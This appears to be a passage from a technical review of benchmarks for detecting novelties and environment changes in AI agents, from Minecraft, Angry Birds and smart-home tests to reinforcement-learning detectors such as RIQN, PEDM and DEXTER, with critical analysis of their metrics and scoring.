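Boult and colleagues class the relation and interaction changes as nuisance novelties because they hardly affected the agent's performance. They write in the abstract that the system "detects many nuisance novelties", which is hard to reconcile with detection rates of 3% and 1%. But a harmless change can evidently be easy to detect, since the agent detected the change in every run with altered balls and performed normally in 93% of them.

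What the agent measured is a better explanation for the gap. The builders had expected "interactions" to mean contact between the balls and the cart, but they now suspect that the novelties concerned how the balls affected one another. The agent's score pooled the data from all the balls, which discarded the evidence of such a change before the detector could use it. The builders had expected "relations" to include a tilted floor or altered friction, and they suggest that random collisions and errors in the agent's predictions hid the effect.

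The table leaves out two delays because the published averages are misleading. For interaction changes of medium difficulty, the agent detected the change in one of 30 runs, and the paper gives a delay of 5.1 episodes. A single run can't have a fractional delay, so the average apparently counts the 29 missed runs as zero, which would mean the one detection took 153 episodes.

The builders also compared the detector with a simpler version, but not at the same false alarm rate. The simpler version assumed bell curves and ignored any value within three standard deviations of the mean. It detected the change in 72% of the runs with altered balls and 77% of those with altered actions. It raised false alarms in the remaining 28% and 23%, so it never missed a change. It was also faster, with delays of 2.7 and 4.9 episodes. A higher threshold might have closed some of the gap between the two versions.

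### NovelCraft and the frames that show nothing new

The programme's Minecraft domain ran on a platform described in *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* (Goss, Steininger and colleagues, 2023). NovelGridworlds is a separate framework that offers novelties in a simpler grid world inspired by Minecraft. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of what an agent saw as it gathered materials and built a pogo stick. Some episodes include one of 53 modifications, which either add an unfamiliar object, such as a jukebox or a block of TNT, or change the game in a way that affects the task, for example by fencing off the trees. Because the recordings are fixed, a detector can't change where the agent looks to get a better view.

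In a typical changed episode, only about a quarter of the frames show the novelty, so a detector's score depends on how the other frames are labelled. If every frame counts as changed, a detector that recognises the object perfectly whenever it's visible, and does no better than chance elsewhere, gets an AUROC of only 0.625. If frames without the object count as unchanged, a detector with a memory loses points for still reporting the jukebox after the agent has turned away.

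The right label for a frame depends on what the detector is for. If it classifies single images, a frame that shows nothing new is normal. If it detects whether the environment has changed, every frame from the first sighting of the change onwards should count as changed. Frames between the change and that sighting belong to neither group, because the agent has had no chance to notice the change.

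Feeney and colleagues judged single images, and from changed episodes they left out any frame in which the novelty fills less than 1% of the picture, a patch about 26 pixels square in a 256-by-256 image. Only 3,530 of the 20,988 frames from changed test episodes remain. This makes the labels more reliable but removes distant views of the novelty, including some that might have given the earliest warning.

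Even on the remaining frames, the best detector depended on the measure. A method called NDCC had the highest AUROC, at 0.75. Feeney and colleagues also compared the methods with each threshold set to catch 95% of novel frames. A simple autoencoder, which scores images by how badly it reconstructs them, did best on this measure, but it still raised false alarms on 78% of normal frames. When they required 80% of alarms to be correct, no method found more than 3% of the novel frames.

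They also scored whole episodes, using only changes that affected the game. When set to catch 95% of changed episodes, a detector that combined images with a list of the objects in the world took an average of 6.9 frames to raise an alarm and raised false alarms in 66% of unchanged episodes. A stricter threshold, at which 95% of alarms were correct, cut false alarms to 22% of unchanged episodes, but the average delay rose to 12.7 frames and the detector caught only 75% of changed episodes. That 95% is less impressive than it looks, because the published rates imply that about 85% of the test episodes contained a novelty, so most alarms would be correct even if raised at random.

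### After the programme

Other projects also adopted the programme's measures. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) applies CDT to a simulated military mission and gives half marks to an agent that detects a novelty but understands it only well enough to abort. In their 2024 review, *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue that a fully developed system should be not just robust but "antifragile", getting better at handling adverse events by encountering them, as an immune system does.

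The smart-home study by Holder and colleagues followed the programme's protocol. Its agent, OTACON, learns a probability model of the nominal data, scores each new observation by −log p, and looks for a lasting shift in the scores. OTACON's builders didn't learn what the novelties were until after the evaluation. The researchers compared OTACON with IncKS, a standard method that tests each feature separately for a shift. Each row of the table covers 90 trials.

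| What changed | OTACON: CDT | OTACON: trials with a false alarm | OTACON: delay from onset | IncKS: CDT | IncKS: trials with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive sensors switched on | 17% | 0% | 103 days | 22% | 78% |
| Resident's routine shifted | 94% | 3% | 14 days | 12% | 88% |
| Another resident's data mixed in | 90% | 2% | 7 days | 89% | 11% |
| Sensors in one room switched off | 17% | 1% | 95 days | 37% | 63% |
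| Visitors in the home | 91% | 9% | 1 day | 87% | 14% |
| Cold set off motion sensors | 57% | 11% | 37 days | 90% | 9% |
| Resident faked leaving home | 87% | 0% | 19 days | 28% | 72% |
| Daily activities sped up | 22% | 0% | 48 days | 29% | 71% |

Holder and colleagues conclude that OTACON is the better detector overall. Its false alarms are much rarer, but IncKS did better on the motion sensors by every measure, with a delay of 30 days. The researchers also adjusted IncKS's settings after its first results were poor, an advantage that OTACON's builders didn't have on the sealed novelties.

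The first row is the most surprising. Sensors that had always read zero began to give readings, so a single reading could have revealed the change. Yet OTACON correctly detected it in only 17% of trials. Holder and colleagues explain that the change didn't reduce the agent's accuracy, so it had little need to detect or adapt to the change. Missing the change may be acceptable in a system that only labels activities, but an operator who wants to know about every change would consider it a failure.

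The scoring also has a weakness, because the published schedule always put onset between day 30 and day 50. An agent that ignored the sensors and reported a novelty on day 51 would achieve a CDT of 100%, with no false alarms before onset and an average delay of about 11 days. OTACON was slower than that on six of the eight changes. The timing therefore has to be as secret as the novelties, and trials without any change are needed to catch an agent that reports a novelty based only on the date.

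### What secrecy fixes and what it costs

Secrecy prevents builders from tuning a detector to the test. In much of the later work on world models, builders know which changes they will test on, so they can tune to them. If the CartPole builders had known what "interactions" meant, they could have tracked each ball separately and reported a much better score, and nobody would have learned that the agent could not detect a whole class of changes. The builders plan to make that improvement, but a test on the same novelties would no longer be sealed.

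Sealed tests put outsiders at a disadvantage. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent, DARPA-funded team's evaluation of a Monopoly agent. The agent detected between 32% and 90% of novelties, depending on their type and difficulty, compared with between 3% and 90% for the "best competitor". The results table doesn't name the competitor or give either agent's false alarm rate, so readers can't tell whether the winner was better at recognising novelties or just raised alarms more readily. Researchers who later build a new detector can't enter the same contest. Secrecy can also make it hard for participants to tell a novelty from a bug. Musliner and colleagues end their list of lessons with the question "Simulation Bug or Novelty?"

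Holder and colleagues have since released their generator and trial data, so anyone can repeat the smart-home comparison, but future builders can also study the eight changes before they start. A test can stay both sealed and open to newcomers only if someone continues to invent novelties and run other people's agents on them. Generators that produce unpredictable novelties, which DARPA prefers to ones that pick from a fixed list, would reduce this work, but they wouldn't ensure that the new changes were as hard to detect as the old ones. Even a sealed change can be trivial to detect. Gamage and colleagues point out that if a novelty always defeats the agent's usual solution, the agent only has to notice that the solution has stopped working.

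## Angry Birds: measuring how hard a change is to detect

Keeping a test's changes secret doesn't show how hard they are to detect. In *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2021) set out to calculate that difficulty without running any agent. They used a research copy of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player fires a few birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs sheltered among blocks of wood, ice and stone.

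Pinto and colleagues change an object's physics but not its looks. A stone block with less friction looks like any other stone block until something pushes it, so the player has to hit the right object to notice the change. Almost any shot reveals the change in some levels, but in others it is undetectable because no bird can reach or disturb the altered block. They therefore calculate how hard the change is to detect in a single level, for a player seeing that level for the first time.

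### Which shots expose the change

The calculation starts from the level's layout and a description of what changed, such as "stone blocks, friction". Three modules then run in sequence.

The first module lists the targets, meaning the objects a bird can hit directly. At most two flight paths lead from the slingshot to any point, a low one and a high one. An object is a target if at least one of these paths reaches it without first hitting an object further left.

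The second module works out what each hit would move, and whether that movement would expose the change. One algorithm, which Pinto and colleagues took from earlier work on the game, lists the blocks that would fall, using the rule that an object is stable as long as its centre of mass lies above its base of support. A new algorithm handles sideways effects. It estimates whether the bird would destroy the target, given the bird's type and speed and how much damage the target can take. If the target would survive, the algorithm assumes that a tall, narrow object tips over and any other object slides. It then finds the nearest object in the way and what would fall if that object moved.

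The module sorts these movements into nine cases. A target may break, flip or slide. Other objects may fall with or without rotating, slide to a stop, slide off an edge, flip and stop, or flip and fall. A change to any one physical property is visible in only some of these cases. Altered friction is visible in the three cases that involve sliding, so a slippery block that falls out of a collapsing tower looks normal. Altered bounciness is visible in every case except the one where the bird breaks the target.

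The third module turns the results into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is hardest.

### Two measures of difficulty

Probabilistic interaction difficulty (PID) measures how many of the available targets reveal nothing. If a level has N targets and n of them would expose the change, the share that reveals nothing is

M = (N − n) / N.

If at least one target would expose the change, the calculation stops. Otherwise, it assumes that the player shoots at the "best target", updates the layout and recalculates M for the next bird. PID is the sum of the M values divided by the number of birds.

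Best-shot interaction difficulty (BID) assumes that the player always shoots at the best target. It is the number of shots before the first one that exposes the change, divided by the number of birds. If no shot exposes the change, BID is 1.

The best target is the one whose hit moves the most objects or, when the change affects a whole material, the most kinds of material. This is only a guess at the most informative shot.

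Suppose a level has five targets: a wooden post, a pig it holds up, a second pig, a stone block on the ground, and an ice block just behind that stone block. The post also holds up another stone block, which birds can't hit because the first pig and an overhead platform shield it. If a bird hits a pig or the ice, the target breaks and nothing else moves. If a bird hits the post, the upper stone block falls. If a bird hits the lower stone block, it slides into the ice.

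Now suppose all stone blocks have altered friction and the player has three birds. Only a hit on the lower stone block exposes the change, so M is 4/5 and PID is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. The best first target is the post, because hitting it moves wood, stone and a pig, while hitting the lower stone block moves only stone and ice. The first shot therefore doesn't expose the change, and if the lower block is the best target for the second bird, BID is 1/3.

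If the bounciness of the stone blocks changes instead, hitting the post also reveals the change. M falls to 3/5, and the first best shot is enough to detect it.

| Change to the stone blocks | Birds | PID | BID | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 3 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Friction | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Bounciness | 3 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Bounciness | 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

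The layout is the same in all four rows, yet the average ranges from 0.10 to 0.90. How hard a change in friction is to detect depends on the level and the number of birds.

Despite its name, PID isn't the probability of missing the change. If a player chose each target at random, and the same five targets stayed available after every shot, the player would miss the friction change with all three birds about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), not the 27% that PID gives. PID can also rank levels in the wrong order of difficulty. Suppose that in one three-bird level, one target in 50 exposes the change, which gives a PID of 0.327. In a second level, suppose that the first shot doesn't expose the change but knocks down a wall, after which every target exposes it. The second level's PID is 0.333, which ranks it as slightly harder. But a player who starts with the best target in the second level is certain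 to detect the change with the second bird, while a player who shoots at random in the first level misses it about 94% of the time.

In a 2023 version of the paper, Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that between shots, PID follows only the layout that the best target would leave behind, because following every possible shot would take too long.

### The test with 20 players

No open-world agents for Angry Birds were publicly available in 2021, so Pinto and colleagues checked their measures on people. They recruited 20 volunteers who knew nothing about the changes. Each volunteer first played 10 ordinary levels, as often as they liked, to learn how objects normally behave. They then played 15 altered levels once each and reported whether anything had changed. The researchers recorded how many shots the volunteers needed and asked them to describe what they had seen.

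The researchers used three novelties: they halved the gravity acting on pigs, so the pigs fell more slowly, made wood four times as bouncy, or let stone blocks take five times as much damage. For each novelty, they generated 100 levels, averaged PID and BID for each level, and called the lowest third easy, the middle third medium and the highest third hard. They picked the test levels at random from these groups.

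For all three novelties, players detected the change most often in the easy levels and least often in the hard ones. The difference was clearest for the slow-falling pigs, which every player detected in the easy levels and nobody detected in the hard ones. Players can notice the slow fall only when a pig falls, and in the hard levels few shots, if any, would have brought one down.

Among players who detected the change, those in harder levels generally used a larger share of their birds. With the tougher stone, however, players needed fewer shots in the medium levels than in the easy ones. Pinto and colleagues observed that some players kept shooting to make sure after they had noticed the change, while others never noticed it.

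That explanation is plausible, but the averages may also have added to the effect because they leave out everyone who missed the change. If only the sharpest players detect a change in medium levels, while slower players also detect it in easy levels, the average for the easy levels goes up.

The experiment broadly supports the ranking, but it was small. Its 15 levels covered nine combinations of novelty and difficulty, an average of fewer than two levels per combination, so one odd level could change a result. All 15 levels contained a change, so the test couldn't measure false alarms, although the descriptions helped to rule out guesses. Players also met each novelty several times, so someone who had noticed slow pigs once could look for them later. The difficulty measures and the shot counts are both fractions of the available birds. If the levels had different numbers of birds, that alone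 would produce some agreement between the two, because extra birds lower both the calculated difficulty and the share of birds a player uses.

### What the measures assume

Pinto and colleagues assume a perfect detector, one that knows exactly how every object normally moves and recognises any departure at once. They chose this because real agents differ, and they describe the result as a lower bound on difficulty. The assumption is least realistic for the stone novelty. A block that survives a hit is evidence of a change only if a normal block would have broken, and after ten practice levels a player may not be sure that it would have. It is then sensible to take extra shots to confirm a suspicion. The evidence has to build up, as with the jamming lock, but PID and BID treat each shot as either conclusive or uninformative.

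The measures also require the designer to know what has changed and where. Designers rating a test know this because they made the change, but nobody can use PID to judge how likely a deployed agent is to miss an unknown change. Knowledge of the change also affects the choice of best target. If the player has learned that the wooden objects are normal, for example, moving them doesn't count. BID therefore describes a player who already has some idea of what to look for.

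Neither measure accounts for the size of the change. Pinto and colleagues note that doubling an object's mass gives the same difficulty as tripling it. By the same logic, a 1% change in friction would be rated as easy to detect as a tenfold one. But for the lock, a larger rise in jams took far fewer attempts to detect. The Angry Birds experiment couldn't show how much this omission matters, because all three of its changes were large.

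Both measures are meant to be independent of the agent, which makes them useful for comparing tests, but they don't account for how a particular agent plays. Pig Shooter, a simple program that fires only at pigs, would never move a stone block in the invented level, so it would miss the friction change every time, even with a perfect detector and a level difficulty of only 0.30. To tell whether a miss came from a poor detector or an uninformative policy, an evaluator would also need to check whether any of the agent's shots exposed the change.

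The physics is also approximate. The algorithms can't predict where a falling object lands or what it hits there. The nine cases cover most but not all visible movements. Another game would need its own analysis of how objects move.

### NovPhy: eight changes in five settings

Gamage and colleagues, from the same research group, later built a larger Angry Birds test, *NovPhy*. It has one novelty for each of the eight SAIL-ON levels and uses each novelty in five kinds of task. The player has to destroy pigs with a single force or with several forces, or make an object roll, fall or slide into them. This gives 40 combinations, with 350 ready-made tasks for each.

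The 47 human participants each played ten trials, each with one to four ordinary tasks followed by four altered ones. They correctly detected the change in 96% of trials. Their average delay was 1.07 tasks, where 1 means they noticed the change in the first altered task.

Three of the eight changes (the last three rows of the table) are invisible until an object interacts with them, and these took people slightly longer. The percentages are correctly detected trials (CDT), averaged over the five kinds of task.

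| What changed | People | People's delay (tasks) | Datalab | Eagle's Wing | Pig Shooter | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block had a new colour | 100% | 1.03 | 65% | 57% | 25% | 23% |
| A fan blew objects to the right | 95% | 1.05 | 49% | 42% | 17% | 24% |
| The slingshot moved to the other side | 100% | 1.02 | 27% | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| Gravity reversed | 96% | 1.00 | 44% | 35% | 1% | 40% |
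| A storm followed the first bird | 97% | 1.02 | 46% | 46% | 7% | 26% |
| An existing updraft became stronger | 90% | 1.19 | 44% | 49% | 24% | 17% |
| Round wooden objects became magnetic | 95% | 1.14 | 42% | 46% | 18% | 55% |
| The updraft pushed down instead of up | 92% | 1.12 | 43% | 55% | 19% | 39% |

Players were worst at detecting the change when the updraft became stronger in the single-force tasks. They only had to adjust their aim slightly in these tasks, and they did equally well whether or not they had noticed the change. In a few other combinations of change and task, such as magnetic objects in the sliding tasks, players who took longer to detect the change also tended to solve fewer tasks.

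Only four of the eleven agents received detection scores, because the researchers told the other seven when the change occurred. Datalab and Eagle's Wing, which follow hand-written rules and are former winners of an Angry Birds competition for AI agents, each averaged a CDT of about 45%, compared with 28% for an agent that shoots at random and 15% for Pig Shooter. The random agent beat Datalab and Eagle's Wing on magnetic objects. Gamage and colleagues explain that its alarms come at random points in the trial, and some score well on CDT by chance.

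### What the agents' detectors could see

The 96% and 45% figures aren't directly comparable because people saw the screen, while the agents' detectors used only the record of tasks passed and failed. The game gives agents a description of every object, including its colours, so a simple check for unfamiliar colours would have detected the new pigs and blocks in the first altered task.

Each change in *NovPhy* defeats the usual solution, so a run of failures should reveal the change, but only if the agent usually passes. *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments* (Xue, 2024) reports pass rates for the same rule-based agents on a related set of unaltered tasks: 15% for Datalab, 14% for Eagle's Wing and 11% for Pig Shooter. An agent that passes 15% of its tasks fails ten in a row about 20% of the time even when nothing has changed.

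The detector that worked best for these three agents compares the pass rate over ten tasks with the known rate for ordinary tasks, and raises an alarm if the two differ by 1.5 standard deviations. For a pass rate of 15%, one standard deviation of a ten-task average is about 11 percentage points, so the two rates must differ by about 17 points to raise an alarm. If the agent started failing every task, its pass rate would drop by only 15 points, which is too little. By this calculation, failing every task raises an alarm only if the agent normally passes more than about 18% of its tasks.

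The agents' detection rates also varied with the kind of task. Eagle's Wing detected 67% of changes in the single-force tasks but 24% in the rolling tasks, while Datalab detected 59% and 26%, respectively. Xue found that rule-based agents do relatively well on tasks they can solve by shooting straight at the pigs, which would give their detectors a larger drop in performance to detect.

### Twelve settings, one published score

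Gamage and colleagues tried 12 versions of the pass-rate detector. Four used the method just described, with windows of five or ten tasks and thresholds of 1.5 or 2 standard deviations. The other eight compared the pass rates in two consecutive windows of five or ten tasks and raised an alarm if they differed by more than 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. For each agent, they published the results from the version with the highest CDT. The random agent did best with consecutive windows of five tasks and a threshold of 0.2, the most sensitive of the four thresholds.

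The choice of threshold matters a lot. If an agent passes half of its ordinary tasks and nothing has changed, a comparison of two consecutive windows of five tasks has a 34% chance of a false alarm with a threshold of 0.2, 11% with 0.4, 2% with 0.6 and 0.2% with 0.8. But a threshold of 0.8 requires five passes followed by five failures to detect a drop, so it would usually miss even a change that made every task impossible.

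Choosing the best of 12 settings on the same trials that produce the published score inflates the agents' scores. Even so, all four scored below what an alarm at a fixed time could achieve, as in the smart-home trials. The agents' trials had at most 40 ordinary tasks, so an alarm at task 41 every time would give a perfect CDT. Its average delay would be 20.5 tasks if every onset was equally likely, compared with about eight for Datalab. In the human trials, a fixed alarm of this kind would have an average delay of 2.5 tasks, so the players' average of 1.07 shows that they were responding to what they saw.

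### Reading a detection rate

Suppose a test contains 100 altered levels, and in 40 of them no available shot exposes the change. A detector that catches 57 changes has a detection rate of 57%, but it has caught 95% of the 60 detectable changes. Another detector might score 80% on a test where every first shot exposes the change. The second detector has the higher rate but is probably worse, because it missed 20% of the detectable changes and the first missed only 5%.

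Pinto's later doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of Open-World Learning Systems* (under the name Inguruwattage), argues that it is "not meaningful" to judge a system on all novel situations together, because some are easy and others impossible. With the slow pigs, for example, the same 20 people could have had a detection rate anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the mix of easy and hard levels. A useful result would give the detection rate separately for each degree of difficulty, along with the false alarm rate.

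*NovPhy* has no such breakdown, and PID and BID as they stand couldn't supply one for most of its changes, which involve wind, gravity or the position of the slingshot. The human results are a partial substitute. People detected nearly every change almost at once, so the evidence must have been on the screen, and unobservable changes can't explain the agents' low scores. But people scored at least 90% on all eight changes, so their scores are little help in ranking the changes by difficulty. For example, people scored 100% on both the colour changes and the slingshot moves, while Datalab detected 65% of the first and 27% of the second.

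## Simulated control tasks: how the choice of disturbance decides which detector wins

Detectors differ in which changes they can detect, so the choice of changes affects which detector performs best. The best-documented case is a series of benchmarks on simulated control tasks, such as CartPole and Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. At each step the agent receives a short list of numbers, such as positions, angles and velocities. Researchers can alter these readings or the simulated physics. Each group has chosen its own alterations, and most groups have introduced a detector along with them.

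### Two benchmarks from 2021

Danesh and Fern changed the environment at a random point in each episode, in seven tasks that included CartPole and several walking robots. Some changes made sensors dead, miscalibrated, noisy or prone to slow drift. Others added wind, altered gravity, or changed the mass, length or engine power of the agent's body. They chose changes mild enough that the agent didn't crash straight away, because a crash is trivial to detect. In CartPole, the average reward fell from 500 to between 405 and 448.

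Later that year, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead tested detectors on altered environments in which the trained agent failed. In CartPole, they set gravity, the masses, the pole's length or the force of a push to between a tenth and ten times its normal value. In *Pong*, they blurred, pixelated or added noise to the screen image. The alterations applied from the start of an episode, so there was no onset to detect.

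Their detectors measure how uncertain the agent's own network is, rather than predicting observations. The ensemble method trains several copies of the network from different starting points and measures how much their outputs disagree. MC Dropout and MC DropConnect run a single network repeatedly, switching off random parts of it each time, and measure how much the output varies.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that ensembles work best, but their scores support this only weakly. With a pole four times the normal length, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.993 and DropConnect's was 0.987. In Pendulum, another balancing task, the ensemble's best score was 0.619 and MC Dropout's was 0.727. These are each method's best scores, often on different alterations, so they don't show which method is better on a given change. The ensemble did give the most consistent results across repeated trials.

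### RIQN: forecasting the readings

Danesh and Fern's detector, the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), is the same one that was so slow to raise alarms in the later *Kangaroo* test. It uses five networks with memory, each of which learns a distribution of plausible next readings and draws eight forecasts from it. The anomaly score is the average distance between these 40 forecasts and the actual reading, and this score is fed into CUSUM.

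Even for a single detector, RIQN, the best forecast horizon depended on the disturbance. One-step forecasts did badly on slow sensor drift because each drifting reading is close to the one before it, and forecasts 10 or 20 steps ahead did better. But when a sensor went dead, the longer forecasts blurred the moment of the change and lowered AUROC.

Danesh and Fern built and tested four predictors, of which RIQN had the best average AUROC. With one-step forecasts, it scored at least 0.97 on sensory changes in six of the seven tasks, but only 0.78 to 0.87 on dynamics changes. In the seventh task, which uses a walking robot called Walker2D, RIQN scored 0.74 on sensory changes, while a simple random forest scored 0.996.

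Its alarms were less impressive. On dynamics changes in CartPole, it raised an alarm an average of 3.6 steps after onset, but it also raised false alarms on 16% of unchanged steps. A detector that raised alarms on a random 16% of steps would take only about six steps on average. Danesh and Fern acknowledge that their false alarm rates, mostly around 10% of steps, are far too high for practical use.

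### PEDM: predicting what an action will do

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). It consists of several networks, each trained on a different random sample of nominal experience. Each network predicts a probability distribution over the next state from the current state and the agent's action.

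The detector then draws candidate next states from these distributions and compares them with the actual next state. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes a version in which the score is the error of the closest candidate. Suppose a ball normally bounces left or right with equal probability. About half of the forecasts will be wrong on every bounce, which raises RIQN's average distance even when nothing has changed. PEDM's score stays low as long as one candidate is close.

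Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on new disturbances in CartPole, Reacher and two other tasks. They multiplied the agent's actions by a factor, added noise or a constant offset to them, changed the mass of the agent's body, or pushed it with an external force. Each disturbance had a minor and a severe version. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM did better than the other detectors on almost all of the new tests, and RIQN did much worse on them. On Danesh and Fern's older tests, PEDM and RIQN tied for first.

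Unlike RIQN, PEDM receives the agent's action, which should help it detect disturbances that distort actions. But the benefit may be small if the policy nearly always takes the same action in a given situation, because the readings then already imply the action. Mittag and colleagues found that adding the action to a different detector, tested on other disturbances, raised AUROC by only 0.010.

### Noise that changes only its pattern

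Nasvytis and colleagues argued that all these tests left out an important kind of fault, in which errors are correlated over time. A smudge on a robot's camera lens, for example, produces similar errors in one frame after another. The earlier benchmarks used either noise that was independent at each step or fixed changes such as altered gravity. Nasvytis and colleagues predicted that detectors based on one-step prediction errors would miss correlated errors, and they designed a test to check this.

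In their test, noise is present throughout the episode, and the agent has trained with it. Before onset, each noise value Y_t is a fresh random shock ε_t. After onset, it also depends on the previous value:

Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t

Their illustrations use φ = 0.95, so the noise drifts slowly. In a second version, each value depends on the one two steps earlier. Nasvytis and colleagues state that only the correlation of the noise changes, not its strength. Without smaller shocks to compensate, φ = 0.95 would make the noise about 3.2 times as strong, which would be easy to detect.

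The simplest test contains only noise, and PEDM's AUROC on it was 0.51 for one-step correlation and 0.50 for two-step correlation. In training, the previous value didn't help predict the next one, so PEDM learned to make the same forecast every time. Large and small values are as common after onset as before, so the forecast errors keep the same distribution, and adding them up with CUSUM doesn't help. This is the same kind of blind spot as the lamp stuck on red. A memory like RIQN's wouldn't remove it, because the training noise contained no pattern to remember.

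With φ = 0.95 and constant strength, each step after onset still provides −½ ln(1 − φ²), or about 1.16 nats, of evidence. If an operator allows one false alarm per 20,000 steps, or a false alarm in about 1% of 200-step episodes, the formula from the worked example gives a delay of about nine steps for a CUSUM built for this exact pattern.

### DEXTER: describing a window of readings

The detector that Nasvytis and colleagues introduced, DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations), looks at the last ten readings together:

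1. It treats each sensor separately and computes hundreds of statistics for the ten-step window, such as the minimum, the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values.
2. It passes these statistics to an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the nominal data at random points. An unusual window ends up alone after fewer splits than an ordinary one, which gives it a higher score.
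3. It averages the scores from all the sensors.

DEXTER+C applies CUSUM to these scores. The detector needs no examples of changes, but it ignores actions. It can also miss a change in how two sensors relate to each other, because each sensor has its own forest.

On pure noise, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 for one-step and 0.83 for two-step correlation. DEXTER+C raised the alarm after 19.8 and 28.0 steps on average, while PEDM with CUSUM (PEDM+C) averaged 200.0, the value recorded when there is no alarm. If the test used φ = 0.95, DEXTER+C took two to three times as long as a detector designed for the pattern would need, which is a reasonable delay for a detector that doesn't know the pattern in advance.

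Nasvytis and colleagues then added the noise to the agent's observations in CartPole, Reacher and Acrobot, where a two-link arm swings itself upwards. They used three noise levels, which reduced the reward of an agent trained with that noise by about 1%, 25% and 50%. The three tasks, three noise levels and two kinds of correlation made 18 settings. DEXTER had the best AUROC in 17 of them and averaged 0.83, compared with 0.59 for PEDM.

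PEDM's best results came in Reacher, where it scored 0.81 to 0.87 on one-step correlation and won the remaining setting. It scored only 0.50 or 0.51 on two-step correlation there, which is consistent with how a one-step predictor works. It compares neighbouring readings, and if the noise is correlated only between every second reading, neighbouring noise values are as independent as they were in training.

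Another 12 settings applied the noise to the environment's state before each transition, which changes the dynamics. DEXTER won 11 of these, but not always by a useful margin. With one-step correlation in Reacher, DEXTER scored only 0.51 to 0.56, and DEXTER+C missed the change in most episodes.

The comparison also included two change detectors from statistics, which scored about 0.51 in Reacher. They were unlikely to do well because they mainly detect shifts in the average, and this change does not alter the average of the noise. In most cases, they raised an alarm within the first few steps of the episode.

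### The order reverses on the older disturbances

Nasvytis and colleagues also ran both detectors on the disturbances that Haider and colleagues had introduced. Each cell gives PEDM's AUROC followed by DEXTER's.

| Disturbance | CartPole, minor | CartPole, severe | Reacher, minor | Reacher, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions multiplied by a factor | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.64 | 0.62 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.69 |
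| Noise added to actions | 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.55 | 0.59 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.62 |
| Constant offset added to actions | 0.82 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.98 / 0.66 |
| Body mass changed | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.73 |
| External force | 0.59 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.69 |

DEXTER did better on nine of the ten minor disturbances and PEDM on nine of the ten severe ones. For severe disturbances in CartPole, PEDM+C detected the change within three steps of onset on average, while DEXTER+C took at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues say DEXTER is slower because it must collect a window of readings before it can evaluate them, and they suggest combining the two detectors.

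The window can explain a lag of about ten steps, but not why DEXTER's AUROC was lower for the severe version than for the minor one in nine of ten cases. Its AUROC on the minor disturbances is also oddly uniform, between 0.71 and 0.76 for ten changes that have little in common. This could happen if DEXTER's scores drifted over every episode, whether or not the environment changed. Mittag and colleagues checked for such drift in their own tasks and found none in DEXTER, so the pattern remains unexplained.

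Detection times don't always agree with AUROC either. When the agent's actions in Reacher were multiplied by the severe factor, PEDM's AUROC was 0.95, but PEDM+C had an average detection time of 196.6 steps, close to the episode limit of about 200, so in nearly every episode it raised no alarm. DEXTER+C took an average of 53.3 steps, although its AUROC was only 0.69. Across the five severe tests in Reacher, DEXTER+C had the best detection time in four but the best AUROC in only one.

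Part of the answer may be that Nasvytis and colleagues report either AUROC or one minus AUROC, whichever is higher, so a detector whose scores reliably fall after a change rates as highly as one whose scores reliably rise. CUSUM raises an alarm only when scores rise. If the altered actions made the arm's motion easier to predict, PEDM's errors would fall, the reported AUROC would be high and CUSUM would raise no alarm. The published tables don't show whether the scores rose or fell, so this is only a possibility. Another is that a few erratic episodes without a change pushed PEDM+C's threshold too high.

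### New detectors and new benchmarks

RIQN, PEDM and DEXTER each came with a new set of disturbances, and each did best on its own set. PEDM's lead over RIQN appeared on Haider and colleagues' disturbances but not on the older ones, and DEXTER's lead over PEDM was most consistent on correlated noise. This can happen without any dishonesty, because researchers who notice a weakness in existing detectors naturally build both a test that exposes it and a detector that avoids it. Their detector's win on that test is then partly decided in advance.

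The practice is defensible because the missing disturbances are real. Besides smudged lenses, Nasvytis and colleagues mention malfunctioning robot joints and attackers who deliberately spread small perturbations over many steps. Without the test, PEDM's blind spot would have gone unmeasured. But a real smudge would probably make the errors larger as well as correlated, and PEDM might detect the increase. Holding the strength constant isolates the effect of correlation, but it probably exaggerates how badly PEDM would do on a real robot.

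The new benchmark is therefore good evidence that PEDM can miss a whole class of changes, but weak evidence that DEXTER is the better detector overall. The results on severe disturbances, which Nasvytis and colleagues deserve credit for publishing, favor PEDM.

Giving PEDM the same CUSUM rule as DEXTER also made the comparison fairer. Otherwise, readers couldn't have told whether DEXTER+C was faster because of its features or because it added up evidence. Both detectors had the same 1% false alarm target, and their thresholds were based only on data from the unchanged environment.

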